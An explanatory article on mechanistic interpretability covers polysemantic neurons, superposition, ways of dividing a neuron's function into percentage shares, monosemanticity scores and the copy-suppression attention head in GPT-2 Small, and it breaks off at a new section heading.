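# Can a Neural Network Component Be Fully Understood, or Only as a Mixture of Features?

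## Neurons, attention heads, features and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody decides beforehand what each part of the network will do, and researchers have to find out afterwards. They disagree about how fully a part can be understood. Some think a single neuron or attention head can have one description that holds for everything it does. Others think most of these parts handle several unrelated things at once, and that the best available description is something like "mostly this, partly that".

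The usual example of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. The neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that no shared property, such as two bright round spots on a smooth surface, explains these responses. They used feature visualisation, which alters an image to increase the neuron's activation, and the resulting images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. It is therefore wrong to call the neuron a "cat detector" or a "car detector", and "cat-or-car detector" fits the responses but names no property that anyone would otherwise have a use for. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands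 for 25 connections that nobody can consider one at a time.

### What a neuron and an attention head compute

A neuron multiplies each activation of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In InceptionV1 this function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron's activation is therefore ReLU(w · x + b), where x is the input, w the list of weights and b the bias. The product w · x is large when the input matches the pattern in the weights, and the bias sets how good the match has to be before the neuron fires. The formula doesn't limit a neuron to one pattern in any human sense, since the same list of weights can have large entries for both whiskers and headlamps.

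Language models mostly use another architecture, the transformer, which has attention heads as well as neurons. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector the model assigns to that token, and every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing itself.

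An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's. For the token at position i, the head computes a set of attention weights Aᵢⱼ over the tokens j that it can see, and then adds to the stream at position i the vector

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ M xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position j and M is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. The attention weights settle where the head attends, and M settles what it copies from there and in what form. These two operations are separable, so a full description of a head has two halves, and unrelated cases could turn up in either. A head might attend to quite different things in prose and in program code while copying in the same way throughout.

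Space in the residual stream is scarce. Each layer of neurons in a transformer is typically four times as wide as the stream, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, roughly 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

### Features and directions

The activations of a layer with m neurons form a point in a space with m axes, one for each neuron. A direction in this activation space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case in which one axis gets all the weight. The dot product of the activation vector and a direction vector measures how far the layer's activity lies along that direction.

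A feature is a property of the input that researchers think the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a floppy ear here". They usually assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. Under this assumption, if the features present have values f₁, f₂ and so on, and directions W₁, W₂ and so on, the layer's activation vector is f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + … . This vector is linear in the feature values, which can be complicated functions of the input.

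"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), who gave the modern account in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered several definitions and were not fully satisfied with any. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is a feature, and the InceptionV1 neuron has a single clean meaning by definition. Yet "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two features. Restricting the word to properties that humans understand is too narrow, since a network that predicts protein folding may well use chemical structures that no chemist has named. Their working definition, which they admit is slightly circular, is that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Its advantage is that "this neuron carries two features" becomes a prediction about a larger network, which should have separate neurons for cats and cars.

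A component is monosemantic if it represents one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to, or acts on, several unrelated ones. Both kinds exist. InceptionV1 has neurons in an early layer that fire for curves of a particular orientation and, as far as anyone has found, little else. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

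It makes sense to ask whether a neuron can be fully understood, but not whether an axis of the residual stream can, because the stream's axes are arbitrary. If we rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, the model behaves identically. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. A layer with ReLU therefore has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

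### Why sparse features can share dimensions

Networks do not always keep a feature in a single neuron. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that seem to detect mostly dogs. The earlier layer had already detected cars cleanly, so difficulty telling cars from dogs is unlikely to be the reason. Olah and colleagues called this spreading superposition and suggested that it saves neurons.

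In current usage, superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so when one is active, measuring along another's direction picks up part of it.

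Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce this arrangement. Their toy model compresses a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In the synthetic training data, each feature is zero with a fixed probability (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss gives more weight to errors on more important features. With five features and two dimensions, when every feature is always active, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stores four, in two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon, where each has only a fraction of a dimension to itself.

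The pentagon shows why this works. Suppose one feature is active with value 1 and all directions have length 1. The readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, 72 degrees away, and −0.81 along the two far ones, at 144 degrees. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero without changing the active feature's reading. A negative bias pushes the small positive readings below zero, so ReLU removes them too. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading, but longer directions can compensate. Without the ReLU, the model can't remove this interference, and a purely linear version never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

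Superposition depends on how often features occur together. If two features share one direction, alternating interference arises when exactly one of them is present and later layers have to distinguish it from the other. Simultaneous interference arises when both are present. If the features are independent and each occurs with probability p, the probability that exactly one is present is 2p(1 − p), or about 2p when p is small, and the probability that both are present is p². For features that each occur in one of every hundred inputs, these probabilities are about 2 percent and 0.01 percent.

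*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features that are each 0 or 1 share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Reading the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) gives the right answer whenever at most one is present. When both are present, h is zero and the readout misses both. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature and ignores the other. Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller. Denser arrangements can fail in ways that no decoder can correct. When three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other and all fire equally, they add up to zero, which is indistinguishable from an empty input.

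These rates assume independence, but real features are often correlated. Two features that nearly always occur together would both be active at a rate close to p, not p², which makes them poorly suited to sharing one direction. Cat faces and car fronts seldom occupy the same patch of a photograph, so on this account it makes sense for one neuron to represent both.

### Storing features and computing them

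The toy model mostly concerns compression. The features already exist, a linear map compresses them into fewer dimensions, and the nonlinearity afterwards only reduces the interference between them. Transformers constantly compress features in the residual stream and in the vectors inside attention heads. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which remain distinguishable in a residual stream of only 768 dimensions.

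A layer of neurons has a different job, which is to compute new features. The nonlinearity acts on the sum of each neuron's inputs, so overlapping features can change each other's effects instead of just adding to them. Elhage and colleagues got small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, which proves that such computation is possible, but it appears to require far more neurons than storage requires dimensions. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of true-or-false tasks, in which storing d such features takes on the order of log d dimensions. A network of fixed depth with m neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of m²/log m of them if it must handle every task in the family.

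The cat-and-car neuron has a ReLU activation and belongs to the computing case, which the toy model does less to explain. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from the toy model to real networks. Overlap also leaves traces in the weights between components. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these traces a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining it in general.

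### Mixed responses without superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some neuron must be polysemantic, meaning it responds to more than one feature. A polysemantic neuron does not imply superposition, although researchers sometimes make that inference. Neurons can give mixed responses without superposition in at least three ways.

The features may be few and perpendicular but not lined up with the neurons. If two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The feature directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers the original arrangement. Sparsity makes such misalignment more likely, because a misaligned neuron causes problems mainly when both features are present, so training pushes only weakly towards alignment when the features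 are rare. Arithmetic can also make a neuron appear to respond to two features. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with ReLU neurons approximating each square. Someone who tests these neurons by varying x and y separately will find some that fire when either is large, and may report two features where the network uses one quantity, x + y.

The network might also represent features in some way other than as directions. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 for a cat, 2 for a car and 0 otherwise, and the two never occur together. Two ReLU neurons in the next layer can separate the cases, although cat and car lie along the same axis and differ only in magnitude. Elhage and colleagues expect such nonlinear codes to be inefficient for neural networks, and the success of methods that assume directions suggests that at most a minority of features are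 encoded this way.

A network may also contain nothing worth calling a feature. For example, a network that has memorised 1,024 unrelated items could give each one a ten-digit binary code across ten neurons. Each neuron would fire for 512 items with nothing in common, so listing them would not explain what the neuron represents. The known constructions of this type need weights so extreme that ordinary training is unlikely to find them, so they show a possible problem with the concept of a feature more than they describe real neurons.

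Bricken and colleagues found another case when they tried to prevent superposition by design. Even when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the neurons were polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two and splits its prediction between them, the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Firing for two features gives the lower error even though they cannot be distinguished downstream. In superposition, the other neurons in the layer provide the information needed to distinguish them. A list of the inputs that activate one neuron therefore cannot show whether it is in superposition. That evidence has to come from the other neurons in the layer,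 as it did when the car feature was found among the dog detectors.

### Four positions

Researchers have drawn at least four conclusions about single components from this material. Some hold that certain components have one main function, which patient work can establish. Others think most components are mixtures, so an accurate description has to account for each feature's contribution. A third group looks for features across a whole layer instead of explaining single components, often with sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The most sceptical view is that a component may have no definite list of features, whatever method researchers use to look for one.

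## What it means to call a component 25 percent one feature and 75 percent another

Researchers who regard components as mixtures sometimes describe a neuron as, say, 25 percent one feature and 75 percent another. A percentage is a share of some total, and a neuron has several possible totals, such as its squared input weights, the number of times it fires, or its effect on the model's prediction error. Most of these also depend on the data. The same feature can correctly be said to make up 75 percent of a neuron by one measure and 10 percent by another.

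### Seven ways to divide one neuron

This example uses a made-up neuron that takes input from two features, A and B, each either absent (0) or present (1). The weight is √3 (about 1.73) for A and 1 for B, the bias is zero, and nothing else affects the neuron. A is present on 1 percent of inputs and B on 9 percent, and they never occur together. The activation is therefore about 1.73 when A is present, 1 when B is present, and 0 on the remaining 90 percent of inputs.

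| What we divide between A and B | A's share | B's share | A's share if B never occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared input weight | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Input weight | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| Number of firings | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Summed activation | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Mean squared activation | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| Inputs with the highest activation | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Rise in prediction error after ablation | 50% | 50% | 100% |

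The squared weights are 3 for A and 1 for B, so A accounts for 75 percent of their total. To get each feature's contribution to the mean squared activation, we multiply its squared weight by its frequency. This gives 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 for A and 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 for B, so A accounts for only 25 percent by this measure. Both percentages are true of this neuron, and they differ only because the measures differ.

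Interpretability researchers often begin with the inputs that activate a neuron most. In any dataset with at least twenty A inputs, this neuron's top twenty are all A inputs, so the neuron seems to detect only A, even though B causes nine out of ten firings.

The last row of the table depends on the effect of ablation, which means removing a component's output, here by setting it to zero, and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. Suppose ablation raises the prediction error by 0.27 nats on A inputs and 0.03 nats on B inputs (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Averaged over all inputs, A contributes 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027 nats and B contributes 0.09 × 0.03 = 0.0027 nats, so each accounts for half of the increase, even though the error rises nine times as much on an A input as on a B input.

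The shares also depend on the kind of ablation. If we replace the neuron's output with its average, 0.107, it has a small output on the 90 percent of inputs where it did not fire before. Any error this causes belongs to neither feature, and the two shares no longer add up to 100 percent. The 76.9 percent that researchers report for copy suppression, the main function of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, is also a share of an ablation effect, not of weights or firings.

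How often each feature occurs depends on the data. If A and B were equally common, A's share of the mean squared activation would be 75 percent, the same as its share of the squared weights. If we removed B from the data, A's share would become 100 percent by every measure that depends on inputs, although no weight had changed. A percentage of this kind therefore needs to be stated with the data distribution it refers to. Whether an explanation should also hold on other distributions is a separate dispute.

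Shares of the weights don't have this problem, but they have others. They depend on the units in which we record a feature. If we write A as 0 or √3 instead of 0 or 1, its weight has to be 1 for the neuron to behave as before, and A's share of the squared weights drops from 75 to 50 percent. They also depend on how finely we divide the features. If B turns out to be two features, each with a weight of 1 and each present on 4.5 percent of inputs, A's share of the squared weights becomes 60 percent. A's shares of the firings, the summed activation and the mean squared activation don't change, because the two halves of B add up to the same totals as before.

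### Capacity, or how much of a dimension a feature has

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a share that needs only the weights. If Wᵢ is again the direction of feature i, the capacity of that feature is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the layer represents the feature. The denominator adds the interference from every feature whose direction overlaps with it. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the layer ignores has a capacity of 0. Elhage and colleagues had used the same quantity in their toy models under the name feature dimensionality, and Shi and colleagues show in one line of algebra that the two formulas are equal.

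The made-up neuron is a layer with one dimension, so the directions for A and B are the numbers √3 and 1. A's capacity is 3² / (3² + (√3)²) = 9/12 = 3/4, and B's is 1² / (1² + (√3)²) = 1/4. In a one-dimensional layer, a feature's capacity always equals its share of the squared weights.

Scherlis and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and we estimate each one by measuring along its own direction, the capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between the feature's true value and our estimate. A capacity of 3/4 then describes how well we could recover A from the neuron. This interpretation depends on the features being equally variable. If A is on for 1 percent of inputs and B for 9 percent, the squared correlations are about 0.25 for A and 0.73 for B, nearly the reverse of the capacities, because the neuron responds mostly to B on this data.

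The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions. Suppose there are N features and D dimensions, and the products Wᵢ · Wⱼ are written in an N by N table with one row per feature. The rows lie in a subspace of at most D dimensions, because each vector Wᵢ has only D entries. The capacity of feature i, Cᵢ, is the squared cosine of the angle between row i and the i-th axis of the N-dimensional space. No vector in the subspace makes a smaller angle with that axis than the axis's projection onto the subspace does, so Cᵢ is at most the squared length of that projection. The squared lengths for all N axes add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most D. For the made-up neuron, the rows are (3, √3) and (√3, 1), which lie on one line, and the squared cosines are 3/4 and 1/4.

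The capacities of the features in a layer do not always add up to its number of dimensions. For example, two directions of length 1 at an angle of 45 degrees in a plane have capacities of 2/3 each, for a total of 4/3 out of a possible 2. The total falls short because each feature is read along its own direction. Reading along other directions could recover both features perfectly. Scherlis and colleagues give an alternative definition that rescales the space first, which gives both features a capacity of 1. They leave open which definition is more useful for realistic models, so the fraction of a dimension assigned to a feature depends on the definition we choose.

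In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, capacities cluster at a few fractions. Two features pointing in opposite directions along one dimension get 1/2 each. When five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, each feature's squared overlap is 1 with itself, 0.095 with each of its two neighbours and 0.655 with each of the two far corners. These add up to 2.5, so each feature gets 1/2.5, or 2/5, of a dimension, and the five together fill the two dimensions. Triangles give 2/3, tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions) give 3/4, and square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions) give 3/8.

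We can't tell from these fractions how a particular neuron's weights divide among the features. If one corner of the pentagon points along the first neuron's axis, that corner's feature has about 40 percent of the neuron's squared weight, each of the two far features has 26 percent, and each of the two neighbours has 4 percent. On the second neuron, the same feature has 0 percent, each far feature has 14 percent, and each neighbour has 36 percent. Rotating the pentagon changes all these percentages but leaves every feature's capacity at 2/5. Squaring also removes the sign of the weights. Each far feature has a weight of −0.81 on the first neuron, so if that neuron has a ReLU, the feature never makes it fire, despite having 26 percent of the squared weight.

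Shi and colleagues therefore treat capacity as a description of geometry, which leaves open which method reads the features out, how accurate the result is, and whether the network uses it. They also count seven quantities that researchers discuss as capacity, including the number of messages a layer can distinguish and the number of functions it can compute. A more basic difficulty is that the formula requires the feature directions. In a toy model these are the columns of a known matrix, but in a trained language model researchers have to estimate them.

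### How training divides capacity between features

Scherlis and colleagues also worked out which shares training should produce, using a model simple enough to solve by hand. The target is a weighted sum of squares, y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ its importance. The model has fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the model adds up the results. With independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is

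(k − 1) Σᵢ (|Wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value. It is large for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally far from it. The left-hand sum is the cost of giving features the wrong weight, including the cost of ignoring them. The right-hand sum is the cost of interference. Sparse features have a large k, which makes interference cheap by comparison.

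A network has limited capacity to divide among features. A feature's marginal gain is the drop in error from giving it slightly more capacity. If feature A would gain more from an extra hundredth of a dimension than feature B would lose, moving that hundredth from B to A lowers the error. At the best allocation no such move is left, so all features with fractional capacity must have equal marginal gains. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal gain is still above this common level at a capacity of 1, and no capacity if its gain is below that level even at 0. This explains why so many features in toy models have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1.

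If a single neuron can represent two features, one twice as important as the other, the formula for the best allocation gives the more important feature everything at k = 5. At k = 11 the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, with weights in the ratio √3 to 1, as in the made-up neuron. As k grows without limit, the shares approach 2/3 and 1/3. If a feature's values, when it is present, are spread evenly around zero, k = 5 means that each feature is present on 36 percent of inputs, and k = 11 means about 16 percent. The importances stay the same, so the neuron goes from monosemantic to a 75–25 mixture only because the features become rarer.

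When k = 3 and the two features are equally important, no split is best, because this neuron's error depends only on the sum of the two squared weights. For a given sum, a 50–50 split, a 90–10 split and a 100–0 split all give the same error. Two training runs could therefore end with different percentages and perform identically.

The proportions are fixed once training ends, since the weights no longer change and capacity is the same whatever inputs we test. But those weights depend on how often each feature occurred in training and how much it mattered for the loss, so a different training set could have produced a different split between the same two features.

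How features share capacity also depends on the architecture. Scherlis and colleagues trained models with several activation functions and found a broadly similar pattern, with sharp jumps between 0 and 1 for common features and gradual sharing for rare ones. But in the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, capacities stay close to 1/2 over a wide range of conditions because features form opposed pairs. These pairs occupy separate dimensions, so a suitable rotation can give each neuron only two features. The model with squared activations puts all its shared features in one large block, where every neuron responds to many of them, so two percentages would leave out most of a neuron's features. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved bounds on the loss of related models that support some of the original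 findings. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) compares an ordinary toy model with 20 hidden dimensions to mixture-of-experts models that divide the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The experts are smaller networks, and a router sends each input to a few of them. In every model, the capacities added up to roughly the total number of dimensions. But the ordinary model represented the most features per dimension and had the lowest error. Features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. The paper calls features in the divided models "more monosemantic", but it uses the word to mean less overlap between feature directions, which does not guarantee that any single neuron responds to only one feature.

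### Three things that "mixture" can mean

A neuron can be a mixture across inputs, responding to A on some and to B on others, as the made-up neuron does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines polysemanticity this way. The percentages then describe a collection of inputs, just as a street can be 10 percent shops without any building being 10 percent a shop. On each input where the neuron fires, one feature accounts for the whole activation.

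The size of the activation may even be enough for later layers to separate the two features, as with the code that uses 1 for a cat and 2 for a car. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined prominent neurons in a Llama language model and found that activations for different concepts form separate bell-shaped distributions with limited overlap. The made-up neuron's features can also be separated this way, but only because each is either fully present or absent. If A could also be present at a strength of 0.58, it would produce an activation of 1, the same as B, and the two could not be distinguished from this neuron alone.

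Within a single activation, a mixture is a weighted sum. Suppose A and B can now occur together. When both are present, the activation is 1.73 + 1 = 2.73, of which A supplies 63 percent and B 37 percent. These percentages describe one input, and the 75 and 25 percent shares of the squared weights no longer apply. The squared activation does not divide cleanly between A and B either. The total is 7.46, with 3 from A, 1 from B and 3.46 from twice their product, so nearly half of it belongs to the two features jointly.

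A bias makes even the plain activation hard to divide. With a bias of −1, the neuron outputs 0.73 for A alone, 0 for B alone, and 1.73 for both together. B therefore adds nothing when A is absent and 1 when A is present. The neuron's formula doesn't determine B's share of the 1.73, though one could average the two values or choose one by convention.

The word can also describe a direction that lies between two feature directions, as happens when perpendicular features do not line up with the neurons. Suppose the layer has two neurons and represents A and B at right angles, with the first neuron's axis 30 degrees from A and 60 degrees from B. The squared cosines of these angles are 3/4 and 1/4, so the neuron's weights are again in the ratio √3 to 1 and its squared weights are again 75 percent A. But both features now have a capacity of 1, because their directions do not overlap, whereas A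 had a capacity of only 3/4 when the neuron was on its own.

Sometimes a network has only a direction between two features, not a separate direction for each. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for a version of the toy model with two features, one dimension and no bias. If both features are common and important, the best weights can be close to 0.71 each, even when the features are independent. The dimension then holds roughly the sum of A and B, and each has a capacity of one half. Features stored in opposite directions have the same capacities, but a ReLU can tell them apart whenever only one is present, whereas the sum gives the same activation for either.

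These cases require different experiments. To establish a mixture across inputs, a researcher can sort the inputs on which the neuron fires. Testing for a weighted sum requires inputs that contain both features, which may be rare. Detecting a direction between two others requires measuring the rest of the layer.

### Scores for monosemanticity

Several groups have proposed single-number scores for how close a component comes to having one meaning, mostly to judge the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) note in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* that there is no consensus on how to define or measure this property. Their score and the one they compare it with both concern mixtures across inputs, but they measure different shares.

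The older of these, the MonoSemanticity score, comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). A separate image model rates the similarity of every pair of images, and the score is the average similarity, with each pair weighted by the product of the neuron's activations on the two images. If images for the made-up neuron have a similarity of 1 when they show the same feature and 0 when they show different ones, the score is the chance that two images, drawn in proportion to their activation, show the same feature. A has 16 percent of the summed activation and B has 84 percent, so the score is 0.16² + 0.84², or about 0.73.

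Filus and Pokuciński's Tversky Monosemanticity Score reduces every activation to on or off, then averages the similarity between pairs of inputs for which the unit is on. It measures similarity by the overlap between the sets of autoencoder features active on the two inputs, so it needs no outside image model. The score depends on the share of firings each feature accounts for, not on how strongly the unit fires. With the same idealised similarities, the made-up neuron scores 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. Neither 0.73 nor 0.82 is a percentage of the neuron that belongs to B, and an even split between two features would score 0.5 on this scale.

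In a user study for the MonoSemanticity score, 71 people answered 1,000 questions about which of two sets of images was more uniform. They agreed with the score 79 percent of the time, and agreement ranged from 56 percent when the two sets' scores were nearly equal to 94 percent when they were far apart. This is good evidence that the score captures what people see in the images. The score is weaker as an absolute measure because it depends on the image model that supplies the similarities. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity between two arbitrary images is 0.52 according to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and 0.07 according to the image model DINOv3. If we replace the similarity of 0 between A and B images with these averages, the made-up neuron scores 0.87 with CLIP and 0.75 with DINOv3.

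The study also reports that no original "neuron" in the tested layers of CLIP scored above 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1. But most of these "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary, so the low scores are weak evidence about neurons with their own activation function.

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) uses another measure with almost the same name. For a given feature, it is the average squared distance between the neuron's activations on inputs containing that feature and the neuron's mean activation, divided by the variance. In the made-up neuron, this is about 24 for A and 7 for B, so the neuron would count as most nearly monosemantic for A, although B causes 90 percent of the firings.

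Other scores do not measure shares. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) generates several verbal descriptions of a unit and scores the unit as more polysemantic when the descriptions are less similar. If the descriptions include both features, a neuron that fires equally often for A and B gets the same score as one that fires for A once for every 99 times it fires for B.

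## The view that some components have one main function

Some researchers think a single description can cover most of what certain neurons and attention heads do on ordinary inputs. A component with one main function may still respond weakly to other things, so these researchers need to explain why those weak responses usually don't matter.

Chris Olah, who worked on both *Zoom In* and *Toy Models of Superposition*, expects components to fall into three regimes. If a feature is important enough and the model has enough capacity, it gets its own neuron or attention head. In the borderline regime, a component mostly represents one important feature, but weaker features share it. With more sharing, components become so polysemantic that nobody can understand them individually. Olah bases this intuition on toy models, and he warns that superposition probably works somewhat differently in attention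 heads. The two-feature calculation by Scherlis and colleagues shows the start of this progression, where features begin to share as they become rarer.

It is hard to tell a monosemantic component from a slightly polysemantic one with a strong primary feature. Olah thinks that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, may well be slightly polysemantic. But he argues that "mostly monosemantic" is enough for many purposes. Researchers can use such components to learn which important features a model contains and to practise tracing circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a task) before anyone has solved superposition. Weights for secondary features are also smaller, so other circuits interfere only mildly with the one under study.

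For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 for its main feature and 1 for a secondary one. A neuron in the next layer receives this activation with a weight of 0.5 and has a bias of −1. The main feature contributes 5, which is enough to overcome the bias. The secondary feature contributes only 0.5, so the total is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. A researcher who doesn't know about the secondary feature will still describe this connection correctly. Olah contrasts this with a neuron that seems to detect numbers divisible by seven but mostly activates, even more strongly, on a wider range of other text. A circuit diagram that treats that neuron as a number detector could be badly wrong.

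The argument works best for one input at a time. A weaker feature can supply most of a neuron's summed activation if it is common enough, as B did in the made-up neuron. That matters unless later layers filter out small values, as the bias does here.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The best-documented case in a language model is L10H7, attention head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. In a preprint, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) wrote that it has "one main role across the entire training distribution". Their peer-reviewed version, *Copy Suppression* (2024), describes this role as a simple rule. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the model less likely to repeat it.

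The paper's main example is "All's fair in love and war". After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", which appears earlier in the phrase. Each token has an output direction, and the model scores the token by how far the final residual stream lies along that direction. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and adds a vector to the residual stream that points away from the output direction for "love". This lowers the score for "love", and "war" becomes the most likely word. Without the head, the model continues with "love and love". The head also stops the model from repeating "Adobe" in a sentence about easy-to-guess Adobe passwords in the same way.

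McDougall and colleagues checked what the head writes and where it attends directly from its weights. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.7 percent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their". They then calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7 percent of tokens, it attended most strongly to that same token.

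The head seems to respond to the model's predictions rather than just match identical words. Word matching could also have explained the attention result, because GPT-2 Small uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. To test this, the researchers replaced the vector for the predicted token with one for a token that the model had just read, and the match became much weaker.

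These calculations use idealised inputs. On real text, the researchers sampled from the 5 percent of predictions where the head helped most. Those predictions accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In 80 percent of the sample, the model had been predicting a word from the context, the head attended to that word, and the word's score was among the ten that fell most.

### What the 76.9 percent measures

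To find out how much of the head's effect the rule explains, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything except copy suppression. The head's output is a sum of vectors from the tokens it can see, and the ablation changes this sum in two ways:

- It keeps the vectors from the 5 percent of these tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point, and replaces the others with their averages.
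- It reduces each remaining vector to the part along that token's own output direction, and only if this part lowers the token's score.

In the example, the head can now do almost nothing except push down "love". If it had been doing something else that mattered, this restriction should change the model's predictions about as much as replacing the head's output entirely.

The researchers measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original predictions π and its predictions after ablation π′:

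D(π‖π′) = Σₜ π(t) ln(π(t)/π′(t))

where t runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. They averaged it over OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data, and calculated

effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression left) / D(head replaced by its average)

Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect, meaning the predictions were 23.1 percent as far from the original ones as they were when the whole head was replaced by its average. Restricting only which tokens the head attends to preserved 95.2 percent, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1 percent. Most of the unexplained effect therefore comes from what the head writes, which is not limited to the output direction of the token it attends to.

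Both ablations cover only the head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. Removing the direct effect raised the model's average prediction error by about 0.010, compared with 0.0016 for the indirect paths. Both increases are small next to the model's total error of about 3.03, so the 76.9 percent is a share of a small effect.

The result also depends on how the effect is measured. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If an ablation halves the probability of the correct token from 0.001 to 0.0005, the prediction error rises by 0.69, but the KL divergence can be as low as 0.0002. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using the change in prediction error. Copy suppression explained 82 percent of the net change, in which harmful and helpful effects cancel out, but only 45 percent when they ignored the sign of each change. In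 the 1 percent of cases with the largest changes, it explained 73.3 percent even with signs ignored. Copy suppression therefore describes the head's strong effects much better than its many weak ones.

A comparison with other heads also makes the 76.9 percent less impressive. When the researchers applied the same ablation to the other heads in the last three layers, L10H7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50 percent. A head can therefore get a fairly high score even if copy suppression isn't its main function. The calculations from the weights are more specific to L10H7, and the case that copy suppression is its main function relies on both those calculations and the ablation.

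### One rule for behaviour on separate tasks

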